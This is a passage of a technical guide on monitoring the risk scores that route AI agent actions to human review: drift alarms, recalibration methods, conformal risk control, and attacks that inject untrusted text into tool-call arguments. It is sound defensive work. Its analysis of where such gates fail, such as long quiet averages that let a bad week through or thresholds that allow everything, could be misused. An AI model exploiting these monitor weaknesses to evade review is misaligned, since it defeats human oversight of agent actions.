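| A quarter ends | Latest 13 weeks of final audit labels | Repeat the baseline report; investigate if the O:E ratio is above 1.28 | Risk analyst | Analyst files the report and closes any investigation |
| New agent model, changed tool or new user group | Change log | Double the audits of affected actions for a month | Head of the agent team | Upper 95% limit of the O:E ratio is below 1.5 |
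| New scoring model or reworded scoring prompt | Change log, or a shift in the daily test scores | Keep the old scorer if possible; otherwise send all external sends and irreversible deletes to review | Gate engineer | New scorer passes calibration tests on labelled past actions |
| CUSUM total reaches 5 | Weekly audit counts | Double audits and halve the threshold for the tool with the most unexpected harm | Risk manager on duty | Cause identified and repaired, and upper 95% limit of the O:E ratio is below 1.5 |
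| One confirmed leak of customer data | Incident report that a second person has checked | Pause the tool that sent the data | Security manager on duty | Security team has closed the route and tested the repair |
| More than 2% of records have a missing field | One day of gate logs | Send the incomplete records to review | Data engineer | Share stays below 0.5% for seven days |

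## Recalibrating the score

Suppose the invented company has investigated its CUSUM alarm and found that a new agent model has doubled the odds of harm in every kind of task. The company intends to keep using the model. Protective steps have limited the damage, so the company can now correct the score itself. The possible corrections differ mainly in how many numbers the company must estimate from new labels.

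| Correction | Numbers to estimate | Drift it can repair | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | 1 | Change in the base rate | Raises every score when only one tool has changed |
| Refit intercept and slope | 2 | Scores that have become too extreme or too timid | Unstable slope when few actions are harmful |
| Fit a flexible curve | 3 or more | Errors that vary along the range of scores | Follows chance bumps in the data |
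| Re-estimate the model | One per coefficient, plus the intercept | Changed link between features and harm | Throws away what the old data showed |
| Add features | At least one more per feature | Risk that depends on something the scorer didn't record | Old records lack the feature |

*Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer tests, says that the first two may be enough if the model still ranks cases well. Re-estimation may be needed if the links between predictors and outcomes have changed substantially.

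### Shifting the intercept

The smallest correction adds one constant to the log-odds of every score:

logit(new score) = δ + logit(old score).

The company chooses δ so that the new scores add up to the number of harmful actions observed. When harm is rare, δ is close to the logarithm of the O:E ratio. If one week's audit finds 12 harmful actions against 6 expected, δ is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all the odds double. The 95% interval for the ratio is

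2 × e^(±1.96/√12), or roughly 1.1 to 3.5.

Four such weeks, with 48 harmful actions against 24 expected, narrow it to about 1.5 to 2.7.

Doubling the odds has the same effect on the gate as lowering the threshold on the old score from 1% to about 0.5%. The number of extra reviews depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the 20,000 unreviewed weekly actions have these scores:

| Old score | Actions a week | New score | Decision after the shift |
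|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 0.2% | Allow |
| 0.3% | 8,000 | 0.6% | Allow |
| 0.6% | 2,000 | 1.2% | Review |
| 0.8% | 2,000 | 1.6% | Review |

Reviews rise from 500 to 4,500 a week. The 4,000 extra reviews cost $8,000 and, if reviewers miss nothing, prevent 56 harmful actions that would have cost $11,200.

Even a little uncertainty in the ratio matters, because a small change in the correction can move a large group of actions across the threshold.

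| Ratio used for the correction | Equivalent threshold on the old score | Extra reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 4,000 |
| 2.7 | 0.37% | 4,000 |
| 3.5 | 0.29% | 12,000 |

After one week of audits, the estimate of extra reviews therefore ranges from 0 to 12,000. After four weeks, it ranges from 2,000 to 4,000, which is narrow enough to plan for.

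Changing only a model's intercept can correct a large calibration error. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (2017), Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues applied a model that predicts slow-growing prostate cancer to 278 men from a screening program. About 49% had slow-growing cancer, compared with 20% of the patients used to build the model, and the predicted odds were about 13 times too low. But the calibration slope was 1.01, so changing the intercept was enough.

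The shift fails when the extra harm comes from one tool. Suppose the scores predict two harmful messages and four other harmful actions, but auditors find eight harmful messages and four other harmful actions. The overall ratio is 2, but the ratio is 4 for messages and 1 for everything else. Doubling all the odds would leave the scores for messages at half what they should be and all other scores at twice what they should be. The company could shift only the scores for messages, but with eight harmful messages the interval for their ratio is 2 to 8.

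### Changing the spread or the shape

If scores have become too extreme or too timid, the company can refit the intercept and slope together:

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score).

This is the same formula as Platt scaling at launch. For the earlier example of a score that is correct at 1% but has a slope of 0.5, the correction sets b to 0.5 and a to about −2.3.

Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept. In the company's baseline report, 75 harmful actions gave a slope with a margin of error of about ±0.25. With 12 harmful actions, the margin would be about ±0.6, so a true slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.5. A company that applied that estimate would needlessly lower the scores of its most dangerous actions toward the threshold.

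A straight line in log-odds also can't correct a score that is right at both ends of its range and wrong in the middle. Isotonic regression can, but it needs several hundred harmful actions, and the company would take about 17 weeks to find even 200 at the doubled rate. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, describe a compromise called beta scaling, which has three parameters:

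logit(new score) = a + b ln(s) − c ln(1 − s),

where s is the old score. It reduces to Platt scaling when b and c are equal. For an agent gate the third parameter adds little, because ln(1 − s) is almost zero for any score below 1%.

### Re-estimating the model and adding features

None of these corrections can improve the ranking of the actions. If the link between features and harm has changed, the company has to estimate the coefficients again:

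logit(new score) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where each x is a feature of the action. The main danger is fitting noise in a short window. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* gives a stark example from lung transplants, with an average of 60 deaths a quarter and 15 numbers to re-estimate. A model refitted every quarter on that quarter's patients had a calibration slope of 0.02 on the next quarter's patients, so most of the spread in its predictions was noise. Its Brier score was 0.118, the same as with no updating at all. Shifting only the intercept gave 0.113 and a slope of 0.76. The invented company finds about 78 harmful actions in a normal quarter, so it would face much the same problem.

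Individual coefficients can be badly wrong even when the overall fit improves. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) updated a European lung-surgery model using data from 1,085 patients in Beijing. Open surgery raised the predicted risk of complications in the original model but lowered it by more than half after full re-estimation. Only 25 of the patients had had open surgery. The AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703.

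Refitting can still be necessary. In *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models of kidney injury on about 150,000 hospital admissions in Sichuan. The incidence stayed between 5.6% and 5.8% a year, but the c-statistic of their new neural network fell from 0.93 in internal tests on 2019 data to 0.78 in late 2021. Recalibration with a positive slope could not have reversed that decline. Refitting on all the accumulated data reduced it, especially for models that used the order of events in time. But the team assessed calibration by recall, which measures the share of cases caught and not whether the probabilities are right. An operator who refits a scorer this way would still need to recalibrate its output.

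Another option is to keep the old model and let the data decide how much weight the new one deserves:

logit(combined score) = θ₀ + θ₁ × (old model's score) + θ₂ × (new model's score).

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, used a version of this for kidney injury in 141,696 patients, and it ranked patients better than refitted models did. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, found a benefit for calibration too when predicting a diagnosis of chronic lung disease in 108,002 hospital admissions. A continually refitted model and two combined models all had AUCs of about 0.92. On an index of calibration error where 0 is perfect, the refitted model alone scored 0.66, while the combined models scored 0.43 and 0.48.

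Sometimes the scorer is missing an important input. Suppose agents push code 1,000 times a week, and 2% of the pushes go to public repositories. A public push has a 5% chance of leaking something and a private one 0.05%, so the average risk is about 0.15%. A scorer with no input for whether a repository is public can be calibrated by giving every push a score of 0.15%, but the gate will then allow them all. If the scorer had that input, the gate would send only the 20 public pushes for review, at a cost of $40, and could stop about one leak a week. The company can't estimate the coefficient for the new input from old logs unless it can find out which repositories were public at the time.

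### Choosing the smallest sufficient correction

Testing each correction separately against the old score tends to favor the most elaborate one. In the prostate example, full re-estimation was significantly better than the original model, but its expected slope on new patients was only 0.86. When Vergouwe and colleagues used only the first 100 men, the slope fell to 0.76.

Their closed testing procedure avoids this by asking whether full re-estimation is clearly better than each simpler choice. It uses the likelihood ratio statistic,

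G = 2 × (log-likelihood of the re-estimated model − log-likelihood of the simpler one),

where the log-likelihood is the total log loss with its sign reversed. For a model with p coefficients, the procedure has three steps.

1. Compare re-estimation with the unchanged model, using a chi-square test with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the unchanged model and stop.
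2. Compare re-estimation with an intercept shift, using p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the shift and stop.
3. Compare re-estimation with a new intercept and slope, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise adopt the re-estimated model.

In the prostate example, the second step gave G = 7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom (p = 0.40), so the procedure chose the intercept shift. For a model predicting death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients, all three steps were significant, so the procedure chose re-estimation. In simulations with at least five events per coefficient, when a model needed no update, the procedure still updated it 5% to 8% of the time.

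Suppose the invented company's scorer has nine features. If every action's odds of harm doubled, one week of audits would give an average G of about 14 in the first step. That is below the 5% limit of 18.3, so the company would usually leave the score alone. Four weeks of audits would give an average of about 28, which exceeds the limit, so the company would usually go on to the second step. There G would average 9, below the limit of 16.9, and the company would usually adopt the intercept shift. The one-week figures are rough because 12 harmful actions are too few to estimate nine coefficients reliably.

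This version works only for regressions, where the number of coefficients is known. The test that Davis and colleagues published in 2019 also works for other types of model, and balances simplicity against accuracy. An operator can apply the same principle to any scorer by fitting each candidate correction on part of the new labels and measuring its log loss on the rest. After repeating this with many splits, the operator adopts the simplest candidate whose loss is not clearly worse than the best.

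In simulations, the recommendations of the Davis test generally matched the kind of drift.

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | Intercept shift |
| Link between predictors and outcome | Refit |

The recommended updates calibrated scores at least as well as more complex ones. On veterans' hospital data, however, small samples led the test to choose updates that later performance showed were too simple. An operator with few harmful actions should expect the same bias and repeat the test as labels accumulate.

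*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how the same group later used the test on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the monitoring system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. The resulting model was better calibrated than either the original or one retrained every year.

Unnecessary updates can make calibration worse. In simulations reported in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were less well calibrated than an unchanged model when the event rate was constant. For the invented company, weekly updates would be much worse. Suppose it resets the intercept every week to match the latest audit, while the true expected number of harmful actions per audit stays at six. In about 15% of weeks, auditors will find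 three or fewer by chance. The company would then cut all its odds by at least half, which is equivalent to raising the threshold on the old score to 2% or more.

### Updating after every label

Online recalibration adjusts the score slightly whenever a label arrives. Gupta and Ramdas's online Platt scaling updates the intercept and slope after each case, much like the dynamic calibration curve used to detect drift, but it uses the new values to make the next prediction.

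The method's guarantee concerns regret, which is its total log loss minus that of the best fixed intercept and slope, chosen with hindsight. For one version of the algorithm,

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) ln T + 1,

where T is the number of cases and B limits the size of the correction, with a² + b² ≤ B². The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. Because ln T grows slowly, the average regret per case approaches zero.

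The bound is too loose to be useful for a gate where harm is rare. Suppose risk has doubled and the company labels 26,000 actions over the next quarter. The best fixed correction would reduce the total log loss by about 30, but the bound allows the loss from online updating to be up to about 320 higher than the loss with that correction. The theorem also assumes that every score is between 1% and 99%, but all of the company's unreviewed actions score below 1%.

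Online Platt scaling may still work well in practice. On four public data sets, which Gupta and Ramdas sorted to create drift, it had a lower calibration error than one fixed correction. But refitting Platt scaling at regular intervals did almost as well, and an operator can test each refit before using it.

Calibeating adds a second correction. It sorts cases into bins by their forecast, then replaces each forecast with how often the outcome occurred in past cases in that bin. If the outcome occurred in 85% of past cases with forecasts between 70% and 80%, the next case in that bin gets 85%. This combination had the lowest calibration error in the experiments, most of which used ten equal bins. In an agent gate, ten equal bins would give every action scored below 10% the same new score, about 0.8% after the doubling, and the company would review nothing. An operator needs much narrower bins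 at the low end, each with enough harmful actions to estimate a rate.

A third version chooses at random between neighboring forecasts, so that an adversary who knows the method can't make it miscalibrated. Its expected calibration error is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T),

where ε is the width of the bins. Even with the best choice of ε, getting this limit down to 0.3 percentage points would take about 200 billion labelled actions.

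Bayesian updating works better with small counts because it starts by assuming that the old score is probably right. In a simple version, the company could act as if it had already seen 12 harmful actions when the scores predicted 12. If 12 harmful actions then occurred in a week when the scores predicted 6, the estimated ratio would be (12 + 12)/(12 + 6), or 1.33. After four such weeks it would be 1.67. This method corrects the scores more slowly, but it prevents one unlucky week from doubling all of them.

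Feng and colleagues use this approach to recalibrate a model with a logistic regression, and prove that the recalibrated model's average log loss can't exceed that of the unchanged model by more than a chosen margin. In their lung-disease study they set the margin at 5% of the original model's estimated loss. The calibration index improved from 1.53 to 0.69, and to 0.45 with a variant designed for a correction that changes over time. The guarantee covers only the average, so the updated model can be worse than the old one for a while, or for one group of patients. An operator who wants the same protection for payments has to run a separate correction for them.

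Both sets of guarantees assume that each outcome is known before the next prediction. With a 30-day observation window, the company audits about 8,600 more actions before the first label is final, and the correction can't respond to drift in the meantime. Fitting the correction to a window of past data adds more delay. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if the outcome becomes steadily more common, a model fitted to a window of data is calibrated to the middle of that window. For a 13-week window and 30-day labels, the middle is nearly 11 weeks old. If risk grows by 2% a week, the corrected scores will be almost 20% too low on the day of release.

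Jenkins and colleagues favor continual updating because it reacts faster, but acknowledge that its outputs can vary from day to day and that no one is sure how to validate it. A gate might allow a command on Monday and hold the same command on Tuesday. For a company that finds a dozen harmful actions a week, periodic recalibration is easier to test and reacts almost as quickly.

### When the gate has prevented the harm

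A correction fitted to recorded outcomes can also lower scores that were right, because the records omit harm that reviewers prevented. In the earlier example, the scores correctly predicted 20 harmful actions above the threshold each week, and reviewers stopped 16 of them. If an analyst pools those records with the 60 weekly harmful events among unreviewed actions at launch, the scores predict 80 harmful events but only 64 occur. The intercept shift is then ln 0.8, or −0.22, which raises the effective threshold from 1% to 1.25% although the original scores were right. Refitting the slope would do more damage, because the prevented harm is missing only from the records of the highest-scoring actions.

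Online updating would repeat this mistake automatically. Its guarantee would still hold, because it applies to the recorded outcomes, whether or not the gate had changed them. Feng and colleagues therefore warn that operators must check that they can measure true outcomes before using the method.

The company should fit corrections to the score using results from its weighted random audits. It should include blocked and reviewed actions only if auditors have judged what those actions would have done.

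### Testing and releasing the new score

According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical research, researchers should know how a model performs on the new data before they update it. The updated model then needs to be tested on actions taken after those used to fit it.

Suppose the company fits the intercept shift to weeks 1 to 4 after the change and tests it on weeks 5 to 8. The old score predicts 24 harmful actions in the test audits, and the new one predicts 48. The new score has the lower log loss if auditors find at least 35, since the break-even point is 24/ln 2, or 34.6. The wrong score has about a 2% chance of having the lower log loss, whether the risk has really doubled or has returned to its old level. The final labels arrive about 12 weeks after the change, so the protective steps have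 to stay in place until then.

During the test, the company can compute both scores for every live action while only the old one affects decisions. This reveals faults that historical data might not, such as a missing field or a slow response. It also shows how many more actions people would have to review, so the company can find out before switching whether the new score would add 4,000 reviews or 12,000.

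The release also changes how many harmful actions the audit should find. With 4,000 more actions under review, the 16,000 that still pass contain about 64 harmful ones, so an audit of 2,000 should find about 8. The weekly CUSUM step therefore becomes 0.693x − 8. Keeping the old step, 0.693x − 6, would cause far more false alarms.

The company should keep the old version available so that it can go back by changing one setting. It should decide beforehand what would make it do so, such as a fix to the agent model that removes the extra risk. It should also label every logged score with its version, because an analyst could otherwise mistake the correction for a sudden change in the agents' work. Finally, it should keep a release record with the data and dates used, the fitted values, the test results and the name of the person who approved the change.

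### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulation has an established procedure for updates of this kind. In December 2022 the US Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release the changes, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the agreed method. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

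The FDA's rules don't cover agent gates, but a company can use the same structure for its own approvals.

| Part of the plan | The invented company's version |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Raise the intercept by up to 1.1, which triples the odds |
| Data | At least 48 harmful actions from random audits, with final labels |
| Test | Lower log loss than the old score on the next four weeks of audits |
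| Expected effect | Up to 4,000 extra reviews a week |
| Way back | Restore the old intercept if the cause disappears or reviewers can't keep up |
| Approval | Risk manager signs the release record |

The plan permits only increases in the score because a lower score lets more actions through, and an apparent fall in risk may come from reviewers preventing harm. The company's risk committee would have to separately approve any decreases, new features, re-estimated coefficients or changes to the definition of harm.

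## Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Recalibration changes the score so that the existing threshold works again. An operator can instead move the threshold. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) show how to use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a target. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it leads to the same decisions even if every score is half its calibrated value. Unlike the threshold C/H, the threshold it chooses caps total harm and ignores the cost of reviews.

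### The rule and its proof

Suppose an operator has n labelled cases, which can be single actions or whole runs, and the gate allows every case that scores below a threshold λ. The loss Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if case i is harmful and the gate would allow it, and 0 otherwise. If the target is α, the operator chooses the largest λ at which

(1 + L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 treats the next case as if it were harmful and allowed.

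With 500 labelled runs and a target of 2%, the sum on the left can't exceed 10.02, so the gate may let through at most nine of the harmful runs. The operator ranks the harmful runs from lowest score to highest and sets the threshold at the tenth score. The gate then holds every run with that score or higher.

| Target | Harmful runs the gate may allow, of 500 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 39 |
| 2% | 9 |
| 1% | 4 |
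| 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.1% | No threshold qualifies |

For a target of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 labelled cases. A target can also be too loose to have any effect. If the gate allowed all of the invented company's actions, about 0.4% would do harm, so with a 2% target the gate would usually hold nothing.

The proof is short. Imagine that the operator also knew the label of the next case, and let λ* be the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The next case can add at most 1 to the sum, so every threshold that satisfies the rule also satisfies this condition. The rule's threshold, λ̂, is therefore no higher than λ*. Raising the threshold never lowers the loss, so

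E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)].

The value of λ* depends on which n + 1 cases there are, but not on their order. If the next case is equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss at λ* is their average loss, which is at most α.

The same proof works for losses in dollars if the largest possible loss replaces the 1 in the rule. The extra term then becomes large when a rare disaster is possible. If one action can cost $20,000, that term alone is about $40 per action with 500 cases, while the invented company's average harm is less than $1 per action.

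The guarantee also holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case. In the example with 500 runs, the true rate of allowed harm would be above 2% for nearly half of possible calibration samples, and above 3% for about 7% of them. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 2% can use an upper confidence limit instead, which reduces the number of harmful runs the gate may allow from nine to four.

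### What exchangeability requires

The proof assumes that the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy this, but successive calls in one run usually don't, so it is often safer to treat each run as one case. The labels must also come from audits that include actions the gate blocked, because recording those as harmless would set the threshold too high.

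Drift breaks the assumption that the next case comes from the same source as the old ones. If the odds of harm double while the scores stay the same, a threshold that let through harm in 2% of runs will now let it through in nearly 4%, and nothing in the rule will reveal the change. The operator needs new labels to find a new threshold, just as for recalibration.

Some results bound how far drift can raise the expected loss above its target, but they are hard to use. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the sum of the distances between the next case's distribution and that of each calibration case. Distance here means total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With 500 calibration cases at a distance of 0.01 each, the sum is 5, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues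 (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use a tighter bound for a threshold set on one fixed distribution and applied to another. It adds the distance only once, so at the same distance a 2% target becomes a 3% limit. But the operator has to know the distance, and needs labels to measure a change in the link between features and harm.

If only the mix of actions has changed, the operator can give each old case a weight wᵢ and use

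(w + Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ)) / (w + Σ wᵢ) ≤ α,

where w is the weight of the new case. As in the WATCH drift test, actions of a kind that has become more common get larger weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right and each kind of action is as risky as before.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for whether a language model should answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. After the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, a single threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials.

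### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to whole agent runs. Each step, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool, gets a risk score between 0 and 1. The score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a run score of about 0.50. Auditors label the steps in the same way, and a run counts as a failure if any step failed. The gate accepts a run if its score is within the limit set by the conformal rule. An e-process alarm can also stop a run before it finishes.

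To handle drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/h) / Σ exp(−dₖ/h),

where dᵢ is the distance between run i and the current run, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Uneven weights reduce the amount of evidence behind the threshold. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If 100 of 500 runs have ten times the weight of the others, n_eff is about 188.

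In one test, Opoku and Banahene built a retrieval task from SQuAD, a public set of questions with passages that contain the answers. A retriever had to find the right passage among distractors, and a run failed if the chosen passage didn't support the answer. They then added more distractors and made the retriever worse. The target was 0.08.

| What the method scored | Accepted failures after the shift | Runs stopped |
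|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.317 | 45.1% |
| Retrieval only | 0.001 | 74.4% |
| Whole run, without drift weights | About 0 | 68.4% |
| Whole run, with drift weights | About 0 | 68.6% |

Scoring only the final answer failed because an answer can look confident even when the passage it is based on is wrong. This result is good evidence for scoring earlier steps too, but not for using the drift weights, since the version without them did just as well.

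The weights seemed to matter more in a second test, in which an agent retrieved passages and sometimes used a counting tool. After the shift, accepted failures were 0.229 without drift weights and 0.055 with them. But the full method stopped 86.4% of runs, and some of its advantage may come simply from stopping so many. In a separate comparison of the method's components, the full version reduced accepted failures from 0.004 to 0.002 but raised the share of runs stopped from 87.0% to 90.4%. Neither the SQuAD test nor the counting-tool test used a commercial language model, so we don't know how large these effects would be in a real deployment.

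### What the 0.08 target promises

The theory behind the drift weights doesn't certify the target. Opoku and Banahene estimate how far the guarantee could be off with a drift margin,

margin = L̂D̂ + √(ln(m/δ) / (2n_eff)).

D̂ is the distance between current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L̂ estimates how quickly the failure rate changes with that distance. The second term allows for chance. In it, m is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the accepted probability of error. In an audit of the method on another shifted benchmark, the median margin was 0.675. Adding that to the target of 0.08 would permit accepted failures in about three-quarters of all runs.

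More data would not solve this, because nearly all of the margin came from the estimated effect of drift. The average effective sample size in the audit was about 705. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ at 5%, the chance term would be about 0.07. Opoku and Banahene reasonably present the margin as a warning that calibration data no longer match current runs.

The target also counts accepted failures as a share of all runs, including those the gate stopped. If the gate stops 70% of runs, a target of 0.08 permits

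0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 27%

of the accepted runs to fail. A user who sees only accepted runs might think that a target of 0.08 means that 8% of them fail. In the test with the counting tool, accepted failures of 0.055 met the target. By the paper's definition, that means about 40% of the accepted runs had failed, because the gate accepted only 13.6% of runs.

An operator can't fix this by using the failure rate among accepted runs as the loss in the same rule. The proof requires that a higher threshold never lowers the loss, but this rate can fall when the gate accepts more runs, for example if the extra runs are all safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the expected loss is almost as large as it can be when this requirement isn't met. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces each loss with its largest value at that threshold or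 any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the gate much stricter than necessary.

Salem and colleagues count errors only among the cases that the model answers, calculate an upper confidence limit for that error rate, and choose the largest threshold that keeps the limit within the error budget. This error rate is closer to what an operator usually wants to know about actions that pass a gate.

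### Separate budgets for risky arguments

A single risk target can also hide harm in a small but dangerous part of an action. When an agent pays an invoice, text from an email may legitimately affect the payment's description, but it shouldn't change the account that receives the money. Rahman and colleagues therefore sort tool-call arguments into roles, such as target, credential, command and content. An argument counts as a violation if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent and the gate allowed it.

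Targets, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of the arguments in Rahman and colleagues' data. If all the violations were in targets, a single 1% budget for all arguments would permit violations in about 8% of targets. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by applying the conformal rule separately to each argument role, with its own budget and threshold. The gate blocks an argument, or restores a trusted value, if the argument resembles untrusted text much more than it resembles the user's request.

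Each role needs enough labels to have its own budget. Targets had 145 to 531 calibration examples for each of six language models, enough for a budget of 1%. Credentials had at most 22, too few for that budget, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands. The guarantee then applies to the average across the pool, not to credentials alone. An agent operator who wanted a 0.1% limit for payments would need at least 999 labelled payments.

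The team froze the thresholds and tested them on recorded agent runs from a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, in eight conditions with different models or attacks. With a 2% budget for targets, the separate thresholds stayed within budget in every condition, while a simpler threshold modelled on an existing defense did so in 61% of conditions on average.

Separate thresholds blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments, compared with 6.6% for the simpler threshold. When the gate rejected flagged calls, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks with separate thresholds, 27.2% with the simpler threshold, and 35.1% with no defense. Restoring trusted values instead raised task completion with separate thresholds to 25.2%. These are estimates from recordings, in which an agent can't try another route after a block.

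The robustness came mainly from separating the roles. Fixed thresholds for each role, without the conformal correction, also met the budget in all eight conditions. The correction did help when the team fitted new thresholds to labelled data from the changed conditions, raising the share of conditions within budget from 89.4% to 97.5%.

The protection a budget gives also depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmark, attackers tried to influence 85% to 94% of targets. If they tried to influence only one target in 1,000, a gate could let every attack succeed and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe calibrating on attacked arguments alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

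### Adjusting the target after every label

Conformal risk control sets a threshold once. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keeps adjusting the target that the threshold is based on. They designed it for prediction intervals, but a gate could use the same update:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the operator's real target, αₜ is the working target for case t, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the gate allowed a harmful case and 0 otherwise. With α at 2% and γ at 0.005, each harmful case the gate allows lowers the working target by 0.0049, and every other case raises it by 0.0001. These changes cancel out when the gate allows a harmful case once in every 50 cases.

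The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working target falls below zero, the gate holds everything, so no harm gets through until the target rises again. The working target therefore never falls below −γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

allowed harms ≤ αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ.

If the working target starts at 2%, the last term is 5, so the gate allows at most 205 harms in 10,000 cases, even if an attacker chose the cases. For prediction intervals, Gibbs and Candès also prove a lower limit on the number of errors. A gate has no such lower limit, because it can't produce harm when the agents are behaving well.

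This update may be more useful than similarity weights. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) combine the two and prove that the long-run guarantee is the same whatever the weights. On simulated streams with a 10% target, the violation rate just after a shift was 9.0% with the full method, 21.4% with the update removed, and 8.8% with a simple window of recent cases. They also ran tests designed in advance to favor the weights and found no consistent benefit, another reason for caution about the drift weights in ToolChain-CRC.

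### How a good average can hide a bad week

The guarantee covers the average since launch, so a quiet period can offset a disastrous one. Suppose the invented company sets a target of 0.2% and updates a working target after each of its 2,000 weekly audits, with γ at 0.005. For 51 weeks, the audits find only three harmful actions a week, even with every action allowed. The 0.2% target permits four, so the working target rises by 0.5 percentage points a week and reaches about 26%.

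When a faulty tool then arrives, the working target is so high that the gate allows everything, and the next audit finds 55 harmful actions. The total for the year is 208 in 104,000 audited actions, exactly 0.2%. But the audit covers only a tenth of the company's actions, so about 550 harmful actions get through that week, at a cost of $110,000.

This example assumes that auditors label every action immediately. With a 30-day observation window, the gate would keep allowing every action for about a month before the first final labels arrived. The bad week could last a month, and the long-run bound would no longer hold in its original form.

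Averages over shorter periods can also hide brief failures. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices, and it stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method did not. However, they averaged over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years. A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods without assuming, as the original method does, that the size of the shift is known. Its method, DtACI, did better than the similarity weights on Opoku and Banahene's simulated streams, with a violation rate of 7.9% after shifts.

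The company could prevent the long build-up by capping the working target at 0.4%. With immediate labels, the audits could then find at most five allowed harms in any week. But a single allowed harm would take the working target from 0.4% to below zero, and the gate would hold every action until the target recovered. A smaller step would reduce these swings but let more harm through before the gate responded.

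Some of this instability is unavoidable, because the number of allowed harms varies by chance even with an ideal fixed threshold and no drift. With a 2% target and 10,000 cases, the expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 14. A method that keeps the total much closer to 200 has to become stricter after bad luck and more lenient after good luck, even though the risk hasn't changed.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that if the permitted gap between the long-run average and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet that limit on any data and still perform about as well as ordinary conformal prediction when nothing drifts. If the gap has to shrink faster, the extra fluctuation is unavoidable. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step falls into this second case.

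Choosing a new threshold each quarter is more practical for the invented company. With 26,000 random audits that include blocked actions and a target of 0.2%, the gate could allow at most 51 of the harmful actions in the sample. The company would still need its weekly CUSUM chart to detect drift between these updates.

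## Handling tools and tasks the score has never seen

Every method for correcting a score or its threshold needs labelled past actions. When the invented company gives its agents a new tool, it has no labelled actions for that tool. The gate still scores each call, and these scores look just like the scores for tools that auditors have checked for months.

### Why a low score on a new tool means little

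Suppose the company's scorer is a logistic regression with a term for each known kind of action:

logit(score) = −6.9 + 1.4 × (edit) + 2.8 × (outside send) + 4.2 × (delete on a shared server).

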